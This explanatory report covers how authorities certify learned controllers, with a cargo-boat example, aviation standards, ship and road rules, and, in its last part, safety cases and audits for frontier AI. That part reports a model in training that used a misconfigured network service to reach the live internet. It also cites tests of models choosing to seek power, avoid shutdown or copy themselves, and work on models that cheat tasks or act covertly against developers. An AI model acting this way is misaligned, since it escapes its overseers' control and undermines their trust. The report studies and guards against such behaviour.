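The most obvious danger is switching too late. The recoverable set depends on the disturbances, so a threshold that is early enough in moderate weather may be too late in a storm. If the disturbance on the small machine can reach 0.15 instead of 0.05, the recoverable set shrinks from ±4.5 to ±3.5. A monitor still set to 4.5 may then switch when the fallback can no longer recover the machine. Designers can use the worst-weather threshold all the time, which causes many unnecessary switches, or adjust the threshold to the measured sea state, though this measurement may be wrong.

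A fault in a shared sensor can disable the controller and the monitor together. If the roll sensor reads 20% too low, a monitor set to switch at 30° will switch at a true roll of 37.5°, and the learned controller will steer by the same false reading until then. Suppose the fallback controller is needed once in 10,000 passages and the monitor fails to switch to it one time in 1,000. If the monitor's failures are independent of the learned controller's, the boat is lost once in 10 million passages. A sensor fault that disables both once in 100,000 passages makes the total risk about 100 times higher. False roll readings also delayed the automatic pull-up of the simulated F-16 described earlier. A monitor should therefore have at least some sensors of its own, preferably of a different type.

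A monitor also can't detect a hazard that its limits don't cover. Tsai and Hariri gave simulated cars faulty commands that were safe to drive but skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden zone or used up the journey's budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and 44% of the journeys succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A version that also predicted the rest of the journey raised the success rate to 73%. If the cargo boat's monitor checks only roll, it may not detect that an upright boat is about to broach.

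Sometimes no fallback is safe. A car can usually slow down and stop, but a boat that stops its engine in high waves tends to drift side-on to them, which is the dead ship condition that naval architects assess separately. Pointing the bow into the waves is safer, but the boat lies side-on during the turn, when a single breaking wave may be enough to roll it over. For the small machine, the equivalent is a disturbance of 0.5 or more, because the fallback's full force then at best cancels the disturbance, and no state away from zero is recoverable. In such conditions the monitor has to act much earlier, by using the forecast to keep the boat in harbour or turn it back while the waves are still moderate.

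### Testing the monitor in extremes

A monitor rarely has to take control, so ordinary trials provide little evidence of how reliably it does so. If the cargo boat's monitor has to act once in 1,000 passages, 3,000 passages contain about three takeovers. Even if all three succeed, the failure rate per takeover could be as high as 63%. Showing that at most 1 in 100 takeovers fails would require about 300 successful takeovers with no failures, which would take about 300,000 ordinary passages.

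Testers can find late switches to the fallback controller faster by starting simulated runs just inside the switching boundary, in the steepest waves of the operating domain, with slow steering gear and faulty sensors. They can also use a falsification tool to search for failures of the monitor. A suitable robustness value is the signed distance between the boat's state and the edge of the recoverable set when the fallback takes control. A negative value means that the switch came too late, even if the boat survived that run.

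Tests of the fallback must start from states that the learned controller actually produces. A fallback may recover reliably from a 30° roll with the rudder centred, yet fail if it takes over with the rudder at full deflection and the boat already turning. Testers should therefore collect states from runs with the learned controller steering, and do so again after every retraining, because a new version may reach the boundary faster or from a different direction.

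Testers also need to check for unnecessary switches to the fallback controller. Spray on a sensor or a brief spike in the measured roll could trigger a switch in a following sea that the learned controller was handling well. The fallback then has to steer in the hardest conditions of the voyage, although its designers may have tuned it for calm ones. If the monitor returns control as soon as the reading recovers, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds, and proving that each is safe on its own doesn't prove that alternating between them is safe. A minimum time in fallback mode prevents this rapid switching, but it is safe only if the fallback can protect the boat for that long.

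## How certification authorities judge learned controllers

A proof, a search or a failure estimate counts towards approval only if a certification authority accepts it as evidence. Civil aviation has a detailed scheme for systems whose failures are too rare to measure by testing, and its authorities are adapting it to trained networks.

### Severity classes and the 10<sup>−9</sup> target

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first works out what would happen to the aircraft if each system stopped working or did the wrong thing. Engineers call each outcome a failure condition. The more severe the condition, the less probable it must be and the more rigorously the applicant must develop the software involved. The table gives the values for large aeroplanes. Its last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

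| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10<sup>−3</sup> | D | 26 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10<sup>−5</sup> | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10<sup>−7</sup> | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10<sup>−9</sup> | A | 71 |

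Regulators derived the 10<sup>−9</sup> target from accident records. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour as the limit for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour for each. Because the target is a share of a total, a learned controller that added 50 catastrophic failure conditions would raise the overall risk even if each condition met the target.

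Engineers can show by calculation that hardware meets such low failure rates. If two independent pumps each fail once in 40,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about 6 times in 10 billion hours. Running two copies of one program doesn't reduce failures in this way, because both copies make the same mistake on the same input. Testers can't measure the program's failure rate directly either, because by the rule of three they would need 3 billion hours without a failure.

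Authorities regulate how the applicant develops the software. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough for level A.

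Software can reach Level A without anyone having shown a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. The main argument for the scheme is that airliners have flown for decades with software developed this way, and coding errors have caused very few accidents. The scheme offers less protection if the severity class or the requirements are wrong. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, an automatic trim function on the 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people, although the software met its requirements.

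### Why tracing breaks down

Suppose the cargo boat has a conventional autopilot, and one requirement is that the rudder must hold its position if the compass has sent no data for two seconds. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do this. A reviewer links the requirement to those lines and to a test, then checks that every line and test traces back to a requirement. A line without a requirement might do something nobody asked for, so the programmer has to justify or delete it.

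In a trained network, the same behaviour is spread over thousands of weights, and each weight also affects how the boat responds to everything else. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), an aviation industry committee assessed whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. The committee summarised the gap in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In conventional software, people write a design for other people to read, and the code traces back to what the function must do. In machine learning, training produces the detailed design, which people can't directly understand or trace to those needs.

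Measuring how much of a neural network has been tested doesn't show a reviewer when to stop testing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% code coverage of a neural network. The program that runs the network is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, so any input executes all of it. A stricter measure would count the combinations of active and inactive neurons, but even a small network has far too many of these to test.

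According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data effectively specify what a learned component should do, and this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the network responding sensibly to conditions between its training examples, which a boat's controller may not do. If the hull rolls in resonance with 8-second waves, the right response to them may not lie between the responses to 6-second and 10-second waves.

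The National Academies warn that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers that turn out to be unstable and crash. Formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

A steering controller is easier to certify than a camera system because engineers can state its requirements precisely, such as "roll must stay below 40°", while nobody can write a precise rule for which images contain a car. For small networks, engineers can also link such a requirement to a proof about the network's output, as Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. They can then use the proof instead of tracing the requirement to individual lines of code, and they don't have to explain any single weight.

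### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach to judging learned controllers is called learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance "on unseen operational data". Bezzecchi and colleagues give the later definition of learning assurance, which covers all the planned work an applicant does to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the resulting system performs, generalises and resists disturbances well enough.

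Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. In 2020, a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, added a second V for learning, making a W. EASA regulates only aviation, but the main steps apply to the cargo boat as follows.

**Operating domain.** The applicant states the conditions in which the whole machine may work, then the narrower ranges that the network must handle. For the boat, the conditions would include 4-metre waves, and the network's ranges might include roll angles up to 35° and steering delays up to 1.5 seconds. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA regards these limits as a proxy for traceability.

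The limits are useful only if the machine can detect when it has crossed them. The National Academies caution that a detector built with machine learning will also make errors. Suppose the boat exceeds its limits on one passage in 1,000 and the detector misses 5% of these cases. The boat is then outside its limits undetected on one passage in 20,000. If a fifth of those passages end in a capsizing, they alone account for one loss in 100,000 passages.

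**Data.** The applicant sets quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, then checks that the data are accurate, complete and representative of the operating domain. Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If the boat spends a thousandth of its time in steep following seas, a representative set of 100,000 minutes contains 100 minutes of them, which may be too few to cover every load and speed. Adding more steep seas makes the set more complete, but it then no longer matches the nominal distribution. The applicant can train on this set but needs a second set, or a set of weights, to estimate performance.

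For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a reviewer would have to examine the simulator, the choice of training conditions and the reward function, because there is no fixed data set to inspect. The simulator generates the data during training, and the controller's actions influence what it generates.

**Training.** The applicant records how each version of the network was produced, from the raw data to the final weights, so that auditors can trace a failure to its cause. Training takes place before deployment, and the weights then stay fixed. If the applicant wants credit for the training process, the training tools need qualification. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, adds that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a boat builder could use an unqualified training program but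 would need much stronger evidence for the simulator used to judge the finished controller.

One of EASA's objectives is a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs. The simplest bound comes from independent test data. Suppose a network is meant to copy a reference controller, and it gives a badly wrong rudder command in 20 of 10,000 test situations. Inverting the binomial tail gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.29% on the rate of bad commands. A one-hour passage has 720 decisions, so even with this good result, the network could average about two bad commands per passage.

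Theory offers another kind of bound, which needs no separate test data. If training could have produced any of *M* networks, then with confidence 1 − *δ* the true error is at most the training error plus

√[(ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*)],

where *n* is the number of independent training examples. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has *M* = 2<sup>320,000</sup>. With 10 million examples and 95% confidence, the formula adds 10.5 percentage points to the error, which is useless for a rare failure. Sharper bounds exist, but they too assume that operation resembles the training data. A closed loop can break that assumption by itself, because one bad command may take the boat into a state that no recorded voyage contains.

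In the robustness step, the applicant tests the controller with small changes to its inputs and in adverse and abnormal conditions. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* gives rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data as examples. Margin measurements and falsification both suit this step because engineers use them to look for the point at which a disturbance becomes dangerous.

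**Integration.** Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small onboard one. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) treats preserving the performance guarantees through this transfer as a fundamental requirement. Suppose engineers save memory by storing the boat's heading error as an 8-bit number covering 360°. The network then receives the error in steps of 1.4°, and the boat may wander by about that much, even though it steered smoothly on the training computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that if the hardware later changes, the applicant must reassess the evidence.

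The applicant must also plan how to record data in service and explain the system's behaviour to engineers and users. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain the network's internal logic.

Learning assurance finds careless data handling, overfitting and conversion errors. It is less suited to finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 passages, because a developer can complete every step with a test set that never includes it. EASA's limits reflect this. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning (training on examples with known correct answers), and none at level A or B.

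EASA does not lower the assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system. This matters for designs with a run-time monitor, since ASTM F3269 allows weaker evidence for the function that the monitor guards. An applicant who wants such a reduction from EASA would presumably have to justify it through the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

### Where the European rules stand

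EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

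The technical guidance is ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or be absent. Issue 2, from March 2024, covered only Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists a person or acts under a person's oversight.

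For the first time, the guidance covers a learned controller that flies an uncrewed aircraft by itself. This does not give the controller a route to approval, because a concept paper is not binding and EASA's plan for the rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 2.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA, in the opening chapters of Issue 3, accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. For reinforcement learning, the relevant change may be that assurance now depends on the quality of training "scenarios" as well as data. If no person watches the machine, an independent oversight system may do so, much like a run-time monitor.

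Another idea is to give credit for a net safety benefit. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This addresses a weakness in the older scheme, which counts the harm a system may cause but not the accidents it prevents. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system might qualify. For most new controllers, however, the benefit would have to be estimated from simulation or limited trials, and an overestimate would lower the standard the rest of the evidence has to meet.

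### The industry standard and its gap

Applicants also need an industry standard that authorities can recognise as a way to comply. A joint group of EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. By August 2025 a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the two organisations planned to publish the standard in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

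The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until a second issue. The group lists a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, responses to comments pending | Not fully addressed in the guidance behind it |
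| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Consultation closed in August | Included |
| ED-324/ARP6983, issue 1 | Draft, due December 2026 | Excluded |
| Gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due June 2027 | The subject of the report |

The way a developer trains a controller can therefore matter as much as what the controller does. Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks to reproduce a table of correct outputs, so their training would count as supervised learning. The rudder controllers in earlier examples learned from rewards, so theirs would not. A developer could train a controller with rewards, then train a second network to copy it from examples. That might satisfy the wording of the standard, but the second network would also copy any rare failure of the first, so an assessor should ask where the examples came from.

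The limit to level C also restricts some aircraft less than others. For the smallest single-engine piston aeroplanes, FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> per flight hour and level C for software that could cause such a failure. A learned flight controller might therefore qualify on a light aeroplane years before it could on an airliner, if the authorities agreed to apply the new standard this way.

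### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual projects instead of a general framework. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA keeps existing processes where they work and settles new questions through issue papers, which are formal agreements with an applicant about what evidence will be sufficient. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI.

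Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project in which Collins Aerospace replaced a slower algorithm with a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. A pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins documented the network's operating domain, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that set out how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements.

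The project shows that a neural network can fit into the existing certification process, but recommending altitudes is less critical than controlling the aircraft. A poor altitude recommendation wastes fuel, while a bad rudder or elevator command affects the aircraft's motion immediately. Level D also has only 26 software objectives, compared with 71 for level A.

The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the standard concentrates on the development process. The agency wants more evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to small input changes, and its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain. Sinha and colleagues' tests of two racing controllers support this view. The controllers had almost the same average reward but different failure rates, and a record of their training would hardly have revealed the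 difference.

Direct evidence still cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the FAA will also need process evidence for critical functions. Military Aerospace says the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance. In the meantime, an applicant with a reinforcement-learned controller has to negotiate with the authority. The applicant will probably start with an uncrewed or experimental aircraft, which the FAA's roadmap favours for gaining early experience.

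### Ships: navigation and stability assessed separately

The IMO's code for autonomous ships, in effect since July, is voluntary. Under the IMO's 2025 timetable, a mandatory version would follow in 2032. The code sets goals, and the country that registers the ship decides whether the evidence shows that the ship meets them, often with help from a class society such as DNV.

Class societies already have a method for technology that their rules do not cover. In DNV's version, called technology qualification, engineers define the intended use, divide the technology into parts and identify which parts are new. They then list how each part could fail and collect evidence about each failure. The method suits learned controllers because it doesn't depend on tracing code. Its weakness is that a team that leaves a failure off the list, such as broaching, will collect no evidence about it.

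The practical examples so far mostly concern navigation. The Japanese container ship Genbu has certificates for automated navigation, and the 55 DNV scenarios that MARIN used in 2026 are traffic scenarios, which test whether a system detects other vessels and avoids them correctly. These tests are necessary because collisions, like waves, can sink a ship.

The 55 scenarios are poor evidence about heavy weather, even if the simulator includes waves. If each lasted 20 minutes, the whole set would take about 18 hours. A boat that capsizes once in 6,000 hours of severe seas has a 0.3% chance of doing so in that time. The scenarios are also hand-picked rather than sampled at random, so a perfect score gives no statistical bound on the failure rate at sea.

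Stability approval covers heavy weather but mostly leaves out the controller. It is based on the hull and its load, and the simplest check for broaching uses only length and speed. A boat could therefore pass its traffic tests and stability checks but still broach in steep following seas because its learned controller corrects too late. An authority could test for this by requiring a direct stability assessment with the learned controller steering, combined with the split-time method, adapted to turning as well as rolling.

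### Roads: planning for unknown scenarios

Car makers have had to think hard about rare situations because nobody can list everything that happens on a road. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous group by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards through road driving, simulation and analysis, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

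A formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing can help authorities estimate how much remains unknown. If testers have recorded *N* unusual events, and *N*<sub>1</sub> kinds of event have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event is of a new kind is about *N*<sub>1</sub>/*N*. With 10,000 events and 12 kinds seen once, the probability is about 0.12%. The estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in the same places, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a new kind of event will be.

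Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, the developer writes a safety case and keeps checking its assumptions after release. The standard doesn't set a particular driving test. If the safety case assumes that the car fails to detect one pedestrian in a million and service data show three, the developer has to revise the argument, if possible before anyone is hurt. This works well for unexpected problems that have harmless early signs, but less well for failures whose first sign is an accident.

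UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a much more specific requirement. When another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s<sup>2</sup>) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. At a difference of 20 metres per second, the limit is 2.0 seconds. The rule also requires the other car's sideways movement to have been visible for a short time. It gives everyone the same clear limit, but only for this manoeuvre. The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems relies more on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer, track and road tests, and reports from service, so it can respond to scenarios that its drafters did not foresee.

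### Prescriptive tests and safety cases

A prescriptive rule, such as the stability code's minimum righting arm, states what a machine must do and how to check it. In a safety case, the applicant chooses the evidence and uses it to argue that the machine is safe enough. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The inquiry had concluded that operators should have to identify the major hazards on their own platforms and show that they had them under control.

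The best argument for prescriptive tests is that their results don't depend on how persuasive the applicant is. HMS Captain's supporters could have written an argument from its good trials and safe voyages that might have convinced many readers, but the ship would still have failed the righting-arm rule. Prescriptive tests also preserve lessons from earlier accidents and let a small authority make consistent decisions without specialists in every new technology.

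Passing a published test is weaker evidence for a learned controller because its developer can train it on the test. If the authority publishes 55 scenarios, the developer can keep training until the controller passes all of them, but its behaviour in other scenarios may be no better than before. Authorities can partly prevent this by drawing new scenarios at random after the developer has fixed the weights. They can also set a clear pass mark without publishing the exact conditions.

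The best argument for a safety case is that it can deal with hazards that no rule covers, and that it shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose the cargo boat's owner claims at most one capsizing in 100,000 passages, but the plain runs in the earlier example limit unknown ways of capsizing only to 1 in 10,000. The evidence doesn't support the claim, because the unknown ways alone could reach ten times the claimed limit. Writing out the argument makes this clear, whereas a list of passed tests might have hidden it.

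*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts this approach to reinforcement learning. It extends AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates the extended method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything. The method is iterative, which suits controllers that developers retrain after each failure they find. The demonstration is modest, though, because a wheeled vehicle can usually stop when the right action is unclear.

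The people who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe, which is a serious weakness. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the critical dangers, and that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Long arguments can also create too much confidence. If a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

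For learned controllers, combining prescriptive rules with a safety case works better than using either alone. The rules can set minimum requirements that no argument may override, such as a stable hull, a minimum delay margin and a number of fresh random runs without failure. The developer then has to explain in the safety case why meeting these requirements is enough for the particular machine and its operating domain. An independent reviewer should be able to challenge the safety case with new tests, including searches for failures with tools the developer has never used.

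## What the assurance of general-purpose AI takes from engineering certification

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can answer questions, write programs and, if its developers connect it to software tools, act on other computers. Although language models differ greatly from ships, developers and governments now borrow several certification practices for the most capable models, which they call frontier models.

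### Practices carried over from machines

The cargo boat's operating domain sets limits on wind and waves. The nearest equivalent for a language model is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the model runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without live internet access. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company do. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The stages define where the model runs and who uses it, but not its range of tasks, which would be the counterpart of wind and waves.

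Severity-based targets have changed more in the move from engineering certification to general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. High means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed, and during development as well for a Critical one. Aviation sets a maximum failure probability for each severity class, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so people have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company admitted its safety rules were outdated and said it was rewriting them.

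Illinois has written a weak form of re-approval into law. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. This is weaker than aircraft certification because developers will only have to report a change, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy an authority after making one.

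OpenAI also investigates incidents and changes its tests in response. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

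### A safety case before training continues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and thought a safety case should ideally conclude with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

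OpenAI has since applied the idea to an earlier step. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers, but a model can do damage while still in training, because it practises by running programs and using tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the same month, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet.

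The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the technical guidelines:

- Developers should check that the training doesn't reward models for cheating on their tasks.
- They should measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- They should let partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox to find gaps in it.
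- They should store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

OpenAI's safety guidelines for training frontier AI cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each run's safety case, and each should have a veto. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

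These vetoes all belong to employees of the company that wants the run to go ahead, so the safety case could suffer from the same bias as the one for the Nimrod aircraft. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff. thezvi also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, much as the ACAS X testers counted near collisions as failures. thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system.

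OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers had proposed, and drew lessons from older industries. OpenAI has nevertheless put safety cases into practice quickly. By November 2026, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. This rule does not ensure that the argument in each safety case is strong.

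### Annual audits and embedded assessors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law will require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law with such a requirement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

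Each developer writes its own safety framework under the act, so a compliance audit may show only that the company followed its own rules. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready for release less than a month after the original, so several versions could enter and leave service between audits.

OpenAI has meanwhile invited assessors inside the company. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. The team will assess four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers:

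1. Training did not encourage such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. It has not occurred in internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These would fit well into a safety case, because each is specific enough for an outsider to dispute.

OpenAI's terms of access are more restrictive than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen access over time. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo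 may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A safety case whose conclusion is a probability needs a way to estimate how often behaviour too rare to appear in a test will occur. A test may contain a thousand queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adapts extreme value theory to make this estimate.

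A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Testers can use it as a near-miss score, like the robustness value for a boat, because two queries that are both refused in a single trial may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000.

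Because *p* cannot exceed 1, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score that has no upper limit,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* falls in a straight line:

ln(share above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, with *a* negative.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that about one query in *n* will exceed,

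*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

(The published version has a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) Converting this score back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst of *n* queries, in which that query's −ln *p* shrinks as a power of *n*.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% above 1 in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, shrinking by a third for a tenfold increase in queries. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases take it to −2.67 and then −1.78. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the worst query in the test did so only once in 10,000 attempts.

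The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If chance makes the 1 in 10,000 figure about three times too low or too high, the correct forecast is 6.4% or 0.3%, respectively. Fitting a straight line also assumes that the tail's shape *ξ* is zero, as Belenky and colleagues do for capsizing. They could support that choice with a simplified model of rolling, while Jones and colleagues rely on a general statistical argument and on how well the line fits.

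### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results from much larger sets. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute from the model without sampling.

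Forecasts of rare model behaviour can cover three quantities, all based on a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when each is answered once, and it can be high even if every query looks safe. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

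A second set of experiments tested for misaligned actions. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for an application. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10. The simpler method fits a log-normal curve to all the queries in the test instead of only the ten highest.

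| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions: behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Dangerous instructions: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method does better in every row, but an error of 1.7 still means being off by a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so these large misses presumably involved very small probabilities. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the tail method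 underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

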